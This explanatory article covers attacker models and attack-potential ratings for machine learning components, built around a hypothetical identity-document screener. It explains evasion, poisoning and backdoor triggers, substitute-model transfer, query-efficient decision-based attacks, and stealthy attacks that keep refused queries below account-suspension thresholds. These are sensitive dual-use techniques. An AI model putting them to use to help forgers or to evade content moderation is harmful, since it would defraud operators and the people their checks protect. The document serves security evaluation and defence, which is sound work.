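# Attacker models and attack-potential ratings for machine learning components

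## The attacker part of a security claim

An attacker model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. Security engineers attach one to a claim such as "this product resists attack" so that others can check it. An attack-potential rating is a points score for the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs. It comes from the Common Criteria (2022), the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards, operating systems and network devices. Both also apply to machine learning, though trained models are open to attacks that ordinary software is not.

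### The component and the attacks on it

A machine learning component is the part of a larger system made up of a trained model and the code that feeds it inputs and acts on its outputs. The definition includes the code because an attacker may find it easier to bypass the model than to attack it. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, extended the point to the whole supply chain. Developers often start from other people's data, pre-trained models and software libraries, and an attacker can tamper with these before the finished model runs.

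In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a deployed model so that the model gives a wrong output. For example, researchers made a road-sign classifier misclassify signs by putting black and white stickers on them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) includes this example in the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

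In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data, or the model during training, so that the model later misbehaves. In another road-sign example from Berghoff and colleagues, the attacker slips manipulated pictures into the training set. The trained model reads ordinary stop signs correctly but mistakes a stop sign with a yellow sticky note for a speed limit of 100. It passes the developer's usual tests because the test pictures contain no sticky notes.

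Some attackers want information rather than a wrong output. In model extraction, they try to learn details of the model, such as its architecture or weights. In membership inference, they try to find out whether a particular record was in the training data.

### Why "robust" cannot be tested on its own

A tester cannot test the claim "this model is robust" unless it specifies an attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, described this as a problem of falsifiability, because a claim of robustness without a stated attacker is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. It is impossible to refute if the developer can answer every successful attack with "we did not mean that kind of attacker". It is trivially easy to refute if every attacker counts, since an attacker with no limits can flip bits in the model's weights or swap the picture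 for a different one.

Most research on evasion therefore limits the attacker to small changes. Write x for the original input, x′ for the altered one and D for a measure of the distance between them. The attacker may then use any x′ for which D(x, x′) ≤ ε. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel, known as the ℓ∞ norm. With that limit in place, robustness has a definite value, which is the average over inputs of

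max L(f(x′), y), taken over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where f is the model, y the correct answer and L the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Evaluators can rarely compute this maximum exactly. They approximate it with the strongest attacks they can devise, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that no attack exists.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained to withstand changes of one size ε degraded substantially under changes of another size. A critic must also test a claim within its stated limits. If a developer claims resistance to changes up to a certain size on one measure of distance, an attack that stays small only on a different measure may be well worth publishing, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break of the claim.

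*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives a good example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full knowledge of the model (white-box access). On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that limit is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. A claim like this is nearly sufficient for a research benchmark, where everyone uses the same images.

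The attacker part of a security claim can precisely describe the wrong attacker for a deployed product. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than optimising pixel changes. The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that Arp and colleagues list inappropriate threat models among ten recurring pitfalls in machine learning for security.

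Research papers usually call the attacker model a "threat model", but they differ on what it includes. Carlini and colleagues expect it to cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses the term for the 23 types of disturbance that a model is exposed to at test time, some of which need no attacker. Work on stealing a model's functionality has no common threat model, and *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) identifies this as an obstacle to comparing results. A reader of a security claim therefore has to check what the claimant means by the term.

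### The running example: screening identity documents

Suppose an organisation takes applications through an online form. Each applicant uploads a picture of an identity document, and a classifier screens it. The classifier returns only "accept" or "refuse", with no score and no reason. Each account may upload five documents a day. Once a month the operator retrains the classifier on 100,000 past submissions.

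All four attacks are possible here. A forger might alter the picture of a fake driving licence until the classifier accepts it, which is evasion. An applicant might upload documents this month to influence next month's model, which is poisoning. Poisoning is possible only because the operator retrains on documents submitted through the form. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same vulnerability in industrial plants, where operators retrain attack detectors on data from daily operation and an attacker can imitate faulty sensor signals while that data is being collected. A competitor might also collect the classifier's answers to build a copy, and someone else might try to find out whether a particular person's passport was among the 100,000 submissions.

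Fraud against real identity checks is fairly common. In the second half of 2020, the American identity-verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used wigs and fake driving licences to pass the same company's verification as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

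### The parts of a claim

A claim that the document screener resists attack needs eight parts. A knowledge label (white-box, gray-box or black-box) helps with some of them, and an effort rating helps with others.

| Part of the claim | For the document screener | Knowledge label | Effort rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component and version | The classifier as retrained in a given month, with its surrounding code | No | No |
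| Attacker's goal | Acceptance of a forged document | No | No |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows of the model, its training data and its defences | Yes | In part, as one factor in the score |
| Access | Five uploads per account a day, with one-word answers | In part | In part, as one factor in the score |
| Permitted changes | Which pictures the attacker may submit | No | No |
| Effort | Time, skill and equipment | No | Yes |
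| Success measure | How many acceptances, out of how many attempts, count as a failure of the screener | No | No |
| Operating conditions | Upload limit in force, monthly retraining, any check by a clerk | No | No |

The claim has to define the attacker's goal more narrowly than "a wrong answer". Carlini and colleagues observe that in malware detection, the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Similarly, a forged licence that gets past the document screener is a security failure, while refusing a genuine licence inconveniences the applicant but doesn't help the forger.

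Access needs its own entry because a knowledge label only loosely determines it. In the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query it, and the label does not specify how often. Test results can also mislead about access. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) examines models that compare images of the same place taken on different dates. Attacks prepared on one model worked much less well on another, but the paper warns against reading this as black-box security, because the experiments did not cover an attacker who queries the target or one who prepares attacks on a better substitute model before trying them on the target.

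*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) distinguishes several kinds of attacker by the inputs they may submit. One may alter a given input as long as its content stays the same. Another may submit anything that looks real to a human. A third may submit anything with the required content, however odd it looks, and a fourth has no restriction. Someone forging a driving licence chooses his own starting picture, so an attacker model that allows only small changes to somebody else's picture does not describe him. If a clerk looks at each upload, the forger needs a picture that looks real. If nobody looks, he only needs one that shows his false name and photograph, which gives him far more pictures to choose from.

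The success measure can change the meaning of a claim more than any other part. Suppose the screener accepts only 2% of a forger's attempts. A forger with one account has 150 uploads in a 30-day month and needs only one acceptance. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. Random testing has a related weakness. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a tester who runs a million random trials on a system that fails once in a billion has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An attacker, however, deliberately searches for the failing case.

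The Common Criteria define attack potential as a measure of the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability. That effort depends on properties of the attacker, such as expertise and resources, and of the vulnerability, such as the window of opportunity. The rating is the sum of scores for such factors, so a buyer who sees only the total cannot tell whether an attack is hard because it takes months of work or because it takes inside knowledge that a former employee already has.

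### Who relies on the claim

The Common Criteria define terms for communicating such claims between parties. The target of evaluation is the product, or part of a product, being evaluated. The security target is the document that sets out the threats to the product, the assumptions about its environment, the security objectives and the detailed requirements. An evaluator checks the product against the security target using a companion standard, the Common Evaluation Methodology (CEM). If the product passes, a certifier may issue a certificate, although the Common Criteria do not cover certification.

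The developer needs the claim as a design goal and to know which successful attacks require a fix. The evaluator needs limits precise enough to decide which attacks to try and when one has succeeded. The attacks tried must include adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs with knowledge of the defence; Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without them to be of very limited use. A certifier has to compare the work of different evaluators, so terms must mean the same thing in each report. The certifier also cares about the component's boundary, because the Common Criteria forbid presenting an evaluation of one part of a product as an evaluation of the whole.

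Buyers have the most to check. They should compare the threats in the security target with their own, confirm that their surroundings meet the stated objectives, and follow the developer's guidance when they install and run the product. If any of this fails, they cannot rely on the result. The surroundings are easy to overlook because evaluators accept the assumptions about them without testing them. If the security target for the document screener assumes a limit of five uploads a day, for example, the certificate does not cover a buyer whose form has no such limit. Monthly retraining causes a similar problem because the classifier in use by autumn is no longer the one that the evaluator examined in June.

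### A vague claim and a testable one

A supplier might advertise the screener as "robust against forged and manipulated documents". If a journalist got a fake passport through, the supplier could reply that the forgery was exceptionally good, that the journalist had tried too many times, or that the classifier had since changed. The advertisement doesn't rule out any of these answers.

An evaluator can test a second version of the claim: "Of attackers who hold one account, know only what the form shows them and upload at most five documents a day for 30 days, no more than 5% will get the June version to accept a forged driving licence." If 59 testers each use all 150 uploads on a copy of the June version and none succeeds, the evaluator can support the 5% figure with 95% confidence, because a true rate of 5% or more would produce 59 failures less than one time in twenty (0.95^59 is about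 0.048). If ten of the 59 succeed, that is strong evidence against the claim.

The calculation assumes that the testers are independent of one another and as capable as the attackers in the claim, but the claim does not specify how capable those attackers are or what a forged licence may look like. It also does not cover poisoning. These matters belong in a scope statement, the part of a security claim that specifies the component, attackers, attacks and conditions the claim covers. The supplier has not yet written one. As the claim stands, a forger with forty accounts could upload 200 documents a day and get a fake licence accepted within a week without making the claim false, because it is only about attackers with one account.

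## Stating what the attacker knows

Security researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge with one of three labels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the machine learning system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. These labels work well enough for sorting research papers, but a supplier who claims that a product "resists black-box attacks" hasn't told the buyer which attackers the claim covers.

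### The three labels

Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture, the hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training) and any defences. Their black-box attacker may be able to query the model but knows nothing else about how the developer trained it. A gray-box attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), or might know the model and its parameters but not the training data.

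The European standards body ETSI classifies attack techniques rather than attackers. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) lists each technique for crafting misleading inputs under "full knowledge" or "zero knowledge", with no category in between. Full-knowledge techniques need the model's internals, usually to compute a gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. Zero-knowledge techniques estimate the gradient from queries, search by trial and error, or use a substitute model that the attacker has built or obtained.

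*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, pairs white-box attacks with perfect knowledge, grey-box attacks with limited knowledge and black-box attacks with zero knowledge.

| Source | Most knowledge | Partial knowledge | Least knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues, general definition | White-box: the whole system, including training data, architecture and hyperparameters | Gray-box: anything in between | Black-box: little or nothing, perhaps with query access |
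| Vassilev and colleagues, on evasion | White-box: architecture and parameters | No separate definition | Black-box: no knowledge of architecture or training data, but with query access |
| ETSI | Full knowledge: the technique needs the model's internals | No such category | Zero knowledge: the technique works from queries, search or a substitute model |
| Biggio and Roli | Perfect knowledge: training data, features, algorithm and parameters | Limited knowledge: typically features and algorithm | Zero knowledge: rough ideas of all four |

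The two white-box definitions from Vassilev and colleagues differ on whether the attacker must know the training data. Someone who steals the trained document screener but never sees the 100,000 past submissions is a white-box attacker by the definition for evasion and a gray-box attacker by the general one. Lacking the data doesn't hinder a forger, who can compute gradients from the stolen model alone. It matters more to someone planning a poisoning attack, who has to predict how his uploads will combine with everyone else's.

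"Black-box" is even looser, covering both a forger who can query the screener and one who has no access to it. Research papers also differ on what a black-box attacker knows about the features, the measurements that a model works from. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) cites one paper whose black-box attacker knows all the features and another whose attacker has only the raw data.

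Many commercial products fall into the gray-box range, where the label is least informative because it doesn't specify what the attacker knows. Suciu and colleagues describe a malware detector with a publicly known architecture, private training data and a mixture of known and undisclosed features. An attacker may know which system calls the detector examines, for example, but not how it scores a program's reputation.

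An attacker's technique is also easy to confuse with his knowledge of the target. A forger who knows nothing about the screener's internals can still use a full-knowledge technique on a substitute model, because he built that model himself. ETSI classifies this as a zero-knowledge attack, and the quality of the result depends on which full-knowledge technique he chooses. A test report that lists only "white-box techniques" therefore does not show whether the testers had the real model.

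Standards bodies are still working on this area. ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (publication date 14 October 2026), covers the consequences of AI-specific threats and how to detect and mitigate them. Its stated scope does not mention classifying attackers by knowledge. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, includes a clause headed "Attacker knowledge assumptions" in its adversarial testing requirements. The draft went out for enquiry in May 2026 and is meant to support the EU's AI Act, so suppliers may soon have to write down these assumptions, whatever labels they use.

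### Listing knowledge item by item

Biggio and Roli break the attacker's knowledge into four items: the training data D, the features X, the learning algorithm f (with the objective it minimises) and the trained parameters w. They write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w) and put a hat on any item that the attacker can only approximate. This gives four standard cases:

- Perfect knowledge, θ = (D, X, f, w).
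- Limited knowledge with surrogate data, θ = (D̂, X, f, ŵ). The attacker knows the features and the algorithm, collects similar data and trains a model of his own.
- Limited knowledge with a surrogate learner, θ = (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). The attacker also has to guess the algorithm, or chooses a different one because the real one is hard to attack directly.
- Zero knowledge, θ = (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ). The attacker approximates everything.

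Even a zero-knowledge attacker knows something about every item. Biggio and Roli argue that an attacker always knows what task the model performs and can infer a good deal from it. If a model tells animals apart, its developer must have trained it on pictures of animals, and its inputs are pixels. A malware author has to find out whether a detector runs programs or only examines their code, because adding code that never executes won't affect a detector that runs them.

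The same reasoning applies to the document screener. A forger who has never seen its code still knows that it takes pictures of identity documents and that its developer trained it on such pictures, some of genuine documents and some presumably of forged ones. He can also guess that it is a neural network. This is enough to begin an attack, although Biggio and Roli's notation classes it as zero knowledge.

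An earlier version of the list, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013), included feedback from the classifier as a fifth kind of knowledge. A security claim is clearer if feedback goes under access, as it did in the eight-part table for the screener, because two forgers who start with the same knowledge may learn at very different speeds if one has five uploads a day and the other has five thousand.

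The FAIL model of Suciu and colleagues is another item-by-item scheme, and Vassilev and colleagues cite it as a way to classify gray-box attacks. The letters stand for features, algorithms, instances and leverage. Features are the model inputs that the attacker can read. Algorithms covers both the learning method and the trained parameters, and instances are the labelled training examples he has. Leverage is the set of features he can change, so it describes a capability and belongs with the permitted changes in a security claim. Suciu and colleagues list it separately from features because an attacker may be able to alter a secret feature indirectly, or may know a feature that he cannot alter.

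They also provide questions for each dimension, which are useful for finding gaps. For features, they ask which ones the developer could keep secret and whether the attacker can obtain exact values. The forger knows that the screener receives a picture, but he may not know whether the surrounding code crops it to the photograph, shrinks it or reads the printed name. For algorithms, they ask whether the type of algorithm, the training method and the parameters are secret. For instances, they ask how much of the training set the attacker knows and whether it is enough to train a good classifier. A forger without access to the 100,000 submissions might still train one on a few thousand pictures of licences from elsewhere. For leverage, they ask which features the attacker can modify and with what side effects. The forger controls every pixel of his upload, but if he blurs the photograph too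 much, a clerk may reject it.

Suciu and colleagues applied their model to published attacks and defences and found unstated assumptions. One of the defences, Reject on Negative Impact, removes training examples that make a model noticeably less accurate. It assumes that the training set is secret, but its designers did not examine attackers who know a lot about the other dimensions. Suciu and colleagues kept the training set secret and still bypassed the defence with poisoned examples that each did very little harm.

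### How substitute models weaken secrecy

An attacker who can't see a model can use a substitute to attack it, although suppliers often claim that hiding the model makes an attack impractical. In the method Biggio and colleagues describe, the attacker collects examples similar to the target's training data, for instance by gathering spam from another source. He labels them with the target's answers if he can query it, or labels them himself if he can't. He then trains a substitute on these examples, uses its gradient to craft an input that fools it, and submits that input to the target. The attack has transferred if the target makes the same mistake.

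Transfer works across different architectures and training sets. ETSI lists several explanations, including fragile patterns in the data that different models learn to rely on, and similarities between the models' gradients. Some attackers prepare their inputs on a group of substitute models without querying the target. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers also used transfer against a commercial product, evading Proofpoint's email protection by training a copy and using what they learned from it against the real system.

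Public pretrained models make attacks easier. Suppose the screener's developer started from a public network and trained it further on identity documents. The forger can download the same network and train it on his own collection, which gives him a substitute with the same architecture and many similar parameters.

If a product's classifier relies on features from a public deep network, keeping the classifier secret may protect very little. An experiment that Biggio and Roli report on the iCub, a humanoid robot, suggests why. The robot's vision system uses a deep network to turn each picture into a set of features, and a simpler classifier then sorts those features into 28 kinds of object. When a picture of a laundry detergent was changed enough, its features became indistinguishable from those of a cup, although the picture still looked nothing like a cup. Biggio and Roli trace this weakness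 to the deep network.

However, transfer is far from certain. Suciu and colleagues tested the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, an evasion attack, on a classifier of handwritten digits. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded 80% of the time. They then limited the attacker's knowledge and compared the success rate on the attacker's substitute model with the rate on the target.

| What the attacker lacked | Success on the substitute | Success on the target |
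|---|---|---|
| The outer border of each picture, 3 or 6 pixels wide | 67% to 86% | 3% to 7% |
| One hidden layer of the network | 99% | 10% |
| 30% of the training pictures | 93% | 18% |

These figures appear to support secrecy, especially about features, but they come from a single attack on a simple task, and the quality of the substitute makes a large difference. Earlier researchers had kept the same attack's success above 80% with limited knowledge. Suciu and colleagues attribute this to how those researchers generated extra training data, which made their substitute match the target more closely.

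Even a low success rate can be enough for a forger with 150 uploads a month. His attempts wouldn't be independent, though, because pictures prepared on the same substitute model tend to fail for the same reasons. He can learn which pictures work from the screener's answers, but not from the substitute, since nearly all of them fool it.

Secrecy can also hinder one kind of attack but do little against another. Suciu and colleagues ran a poisoning attack in which the attacker again knew only some of the features. It succeeded in 63% to 74% of attempts against an image classifier, compared with 3% to 13% against an Android malware detector. A supplier therefore can't assume that hiding the screener's preprocessing, which makes evasion harder, will also protect the monthly retraining.

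### Filling in the list

The testable version of the supplier's claim covered attackers who "know only what the form shows them". Few forgers would limit themselves to that. They can also read the supplier's website, download public models and collect pictures of driving licences. A better statement takes the items one at a time:

1. Choose one attacker, such as an outside forger or a former employee, and make a separate list for each.
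2. List the training data, features and preprocessing, learning algorithm, any public starting model, trained parameters and defences. Neither Biggio and Roli nor Suciu and colleagues give defences an entry of their own, but an attacker who knows about a defence can plan around it.
3. Mark each item as known, approximated or unknown. For an approximated item, state what the attacker has instead.
4. For each unknown item, name the control that keeps it secret and the people who can get past that control. If there is no such control, change the mark.
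5. Review the list when the developer retrains the model, someone with access leaves, or the supplier publishes technical details.

Suppose the screener's developer named the public starting model in a conference talk. Suppose also that an engineer left in May with a copy of that month's model, and that the screener contains an undisclosed check for edited pictures. The lists for June might look like this:

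| Item | Outside forger | Former engineer | Control or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Approximated | Approximated | Only three current staff can open the submissions, but similar pictures are available elsewhere |
| Features and preprocessing | Approximated | Known | The code is in a private repository, but the input is obviously a picture |
| Learning algorithm | Approximated | Known | The public starting model gives away the architecture but not the training settings |
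| Public starting model | Known | Known | None, since the developer named it in public |
| Trained parameters | Unknown | Approximated | The June model is on one server with restricted access, but the engineer has the May version |
| Check for edited pictures | Unknown | Known | Staff have signed confidentiality agreements, and the public documentation omits the check |

Only two items on the list are marked as unknown to the forger. The reason for each mark matters as much as the mark, because "we have never published it" describes what the supplier has done so far and doesn't stop anyone from finding out. A confidentiality agreement is a weaker control than restricted server access because it relies on people keeping their word after they leave.

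Monthly retraining offers less protection than it seems to, because the engineer's May model, though out of date by June, does the same job as the current model, has the same architecture and learned from similar documents. It is probably a far better substitute for the current model than anything the forger could build. The three labels would not show this advantage, because the engineer is a gray-box attacker whether he took the model or only remembers its architecture.

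The list also gives an evaluator evidence for the knowledge factor in an attack-potential rating.

### Assuming the worst or assuming a realistic attacker

Security engineers disagree about whether a security claim should rely on secrets. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Applied to machine learning, his principle suggests that evaluators should test against an attacker with full knowledge. Biggio and Roli favour this worst-case test because it puts an empirical upper bound on the damage. With the same access and the same permitted changes, an attacker who knows less can't do better than one who knows everything and makes full use of it.

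They support their case with an example from malware detection. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious examples. They suspected that the detector's complex nonlinearity was protecting it. Biggio and colleagues then evaded nonlinear classifiers with a gradient-based attack, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that PDF detectors like theirs were vulnerable. The original test failed mainly because its attack was better suited to linear classifiers, so it is stronger evidence for using good attacks than for assuming full knowledge. But an evaluator with full knowledge is less likely to choose an unsuitable attack, because he can compute which features matter.

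Suciu and colleagues argue that tests should assume realistic attackers. They point out that most security-critical machine learning systems use proprietary models, so a test that gives the attacker the whole model can misrepresent the threat. It can also lead developers to neglect useful defences. A developer who assumes the attacker knows every feature has no reason to hide any, but hiding features sharply reduced the success of evasion in the researchers' experiment. Security companies already use undisclosed features to hinder evasion.

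The argument depends on whether a machine learning component contains anything equivalent to a cipher key. A cipher key is random, and its owner can quickly replace it with an unrelated one. The closest equivalent in the screener is its trained parameters, but other people can approximate the data used to train them, and every answer to a query reveals something about the parameters. Replacing them means retraining, and the new model will resemble the old one. Vassilev and colleagues add that widely used machine learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that many ciphers have. Secrecy about a model therefore provides some protection, but much less than the secrecy of a key, and that protection weakens over time.

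The best approach is to test both attackers and publish both results. The full-knowledge test is often easier to arrange, since the developer can give the evaluator the model. The difference between the results shows how much the claim depends on secrecy. If forgers succeed 80% of the time with full knowledge and 10% without it, most of the screener's resistance disappears when somebody leaks the parameters. If the figures are 12% and 10%, a leak hardly matters, but a buyer who sees only the 10% figure can't tell this product from the first.

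The full-knowledge test has to include techniques that don't need full knowledge. Biggio and Roli describe a defence called distillation that later proved vulnerable to attacks prepared on substitute models. Some defences make the target's gradient useless to an attacker, but the attacker can still use the gradient of a substitute model with a smoother response. An evaluator who follows only the target's gradient could report a lower success rate with full knowledge than an outsider would achieve without it.

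## Stating what the attacker can reach, query and change

A security claim should give numbers for the attacker's access and permitted changes where possible. A forger with ten accounts and a friend who labels the training data poses a very different threat to the document screener than a forger with a single account.

### Six capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on machine learning by six capabilities.

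| Capability | What it means | Attacks it permits | Who has it in the document screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserting or modifying some of the training examples | Data poisoning | Any applicant, because the operator retrains on submissions |
| Model control | Changing the model's parameters directly, or sending malicious updates when several parties train a model together | Model poisoning | Staff, or the supplier of a pretrained model |
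| Testing data control | Altering the inputs to the deployed model | Evasion, and the final step of a backdoor attack | Any applicant |
| Label limit | Having no say over the labels of training examples | Only "clean-label" poisoning, which works with correct labels | Depends on who labels the submissions |
| Source code control | Changing the training code or a library it uses | Backdoors and other model poisoning | Staff, or maintainers of the libraries |
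| Query access | Submitting inputs and seeing the outputs | Black-box evasion, model extraction, membership inference, and attacks that drive up computing time or energy use | Any applicant, five times a day per account |

The label limit is a restriction on the attacker, but it belongs on the list because it determines which poisoning attacks the attacker can still carry out. The list leaves out people who can read the model or the data but can't alter them. Their access is listed under knowledge.

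In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger, such as the yellow sticky note on the stop sign, in the training data and later shows the same trigger to the deployed model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. The screener's form gives every applicant control of both, so a forger could upload pictures with a small printed mark in June and put the same mark on a fake licence in July.

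An attacker's control of the source code is easy to overlook when a company pays someone else to train its model. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a model less accurate on the classes he chooses by manipulating only the random numbers used during training.

### What the answers reveal

An attacker learns more from a score than from a final answer. Suppose the screener returned a number for how genuine a document looks and accepted anything above 0.5. A forger could brighten one corner of his fake licence, see the number rise from 0.31 to 0.33 and keep the change. By testing many changes, he could estimate the gradient without seeing the model. The actual screener would answer "refuse" both times, so he wouldn't know he had made progress.

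Vassilev and colleagues call an attack score-based if it uses scores and decision-based if it uses only final answers. Most decision-based attacks work by finding the boundary where the answer changes. The forger starts with a picture that the screener accepts, such as his own genuine licence, and blends it with the fake one to find the point where "accept" turns into "refuse". He then tries slightly different blends, looking for an accepted picture that is closer to the fake.

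In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) consider it unclear whether any security-critical system would return confidence scores. However, the commercial detector of sexual images they attacked rated each picture from 1 to 5, which is close to a confidence score.

A claim should list everything an applicant gets back, including things the designer didn't intend as an answer. For example, if the operator sent borderline pictures to a clerk, a forger could tell from a two-hour delay that his picture was nearly good enough.

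### How many queries an attack needs

The original decision-based attack, the Boundary Attack, needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Debenedetti and colleagues report that later attacks cut this number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

That statement is based on an older study, *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), in which Shukla, Sahu and colleagues attacked image classifiers that returned only a label. They allowed 1,000 queries per picture and counted the attack as a failure if the label hadn't changed by then. Every success therefore took at most 1,000 queries, so a reader also needs to know how many attacks failed.

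The attack uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method for problems that allow few trials. It starts with five random changes to the picture, fits a statistical model to the results and uses it to choose the next change. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, too many for this kind of search. The attack therefore works on a coarse grid, at most 18 squares wide, and in its simplest version changes all the pixels in a square together.

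The table shows results on three classifiers of everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection. The attack could change each colour value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and any wrong label counted as a success. Sign-OPT is an earlier attack run for comparison.

| Classifier | Success within 1,000 queries | Average queries per success | Success of Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 67% | 46 | 10% |
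| Inception-v3 | 44% | 72 | 8% |
| VGG16 | 78% | 34 | 16% |

The averages should worry an operator more than the figure of 1,000. If he read that attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries and cut each attacker off at 900, he would stop very few successful attacks. With an average of 72 queries per success, at most 8% of the successes can have taken 900 or more.

These results don't transfer directly to the screener. A forger needs the specific wrong answer "accept", whereas any of the 999 wrong labels counted as a success against the ImageNet classifier. Shukla and colleagues also tried to force a label chosen in advance, using small images from CIFAR-10. They succeeded 49% of the time with an average of 149 queries, compared with 70% and 76 queries when any wrong label counted, even though they allowed changes twice as large for the chosen label. The screener has only two answers,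 so neither experiment matches it. The experiments also date from 2020, and an evaluator should use the best attacks available at the time of the test.

Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, suggest a more systematic way to choose a query limit. They draw an attack tree, a diagram that breaks the attacker's goal into steps, and attach known attack methods to it. The analyst then computes the minimum number of queries a black-box attack needs and uses it to set the limit. This minimum depends on which methods the analyst has collected, and the limit only works if it applies to all of an attacker's accounts combined.

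### Turning queries into days

An operator can use the upload limit to work out how long a given number of queries would take. The table rounds these times up to whole days and assumes that no account is closed before the queries are finished.

| Queries | Where the number comes from | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Average success on VGG16 | 7 days | 1 day |
| 72 | Average success on Inception-v3 | 15 days | 2 days |
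| 1,000 | The cap that Shukla and colleagues set | 200 days | 20 days |
| 100,000 | The original Boundary Attack | About 55 years | About 5½ years |

Better attacks can weaken a claim about a product even if the product doesn't change. An upload limit that would have delayed the Boundary Attack by half a century allows a better attack to make its full 1,000 queries in less than seven months.

Extra accounts save the forger time and make the classifier less likely to change during his attack. With one account, he needs 200 days, during which the operator retrains the classifier at least six times, so many of his answers come from models that are no longer in use. With ten accounts, he can finish in 20 days, possibly before the next retraining. Answers from an older model would still be of some use, but July's model could easily reject a picture that June's only just accepted.

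A limit of "five uploads per account a day" does not limit a person who can open several accounts. To limit the person, the claim has to state how many accounts one attacker can open and what stops him from opening more. Requiring an email address stops almost nobody. Requiring a code sent by post to a home address would slow him down, although he might recruit friends or buy accounts from other people. The number of days also matters because the attack-potential rating gives points for time.

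### What a refused upload costs

Counting all queries equally can make an attack look cheaper or dearer than it is. When someone uploads a forbidden picture to a social network, the network may suspend the account, while thousands of ordinary holiday pictures attract no attention. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query "flagged" if the classifier puts it in the class that the attacker is trying to avoid, and they write the cost of an attack as

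cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged the number of flagged ones, c₀ the basic cost of a query and c_flagged the additional cost of being flagged. For the screener, a flagged query is a refused upload.

Researchers ran six configurations of existing attacks on an ImageNet classifier, and in every case at least half of the queries were flagged. One reason is that many attacks find the boundary by binary search, repeatedly halving the interval between an accepted picture and a refused one. Finding the boundary among 1,000 possible positions takes about ten queries, and roughly five of them land on the refused side.

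An attacker who wants to limit refusals can start at the accepted picture and move towards the forbidden one in small steps, stopping at the first refusal. This takes up to 1,000 queries, of which one is flagged. The attacker can also take large steps until the first refusal, go back one step and continue in small ones, which takes at most about 63 queries, of which two are flagged. The "eggs" in the paper's title refer to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

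Debenedetti and colleagues then tested the existing RayS attack and their own stealthier version of it on the commercial image detector, using 200 pictures. For comparison, they assumed a moderation policy like Meta's, which restricts an account after seven violations.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed at seven violations each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
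| Stealthy RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The stealthy version makes 86 more queries, but 93 fewer are flagged. Under the cost formula, it has the lower total cost whenever the additional cost of a flagged query is more than 86/93, or about 0.92, of the basic cost, a threshold that almost any penalty for refusals would meet. Stealth is much less worthwhile for attacks that keep the Euclidean distance small, where the stealthiest versions made 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total.

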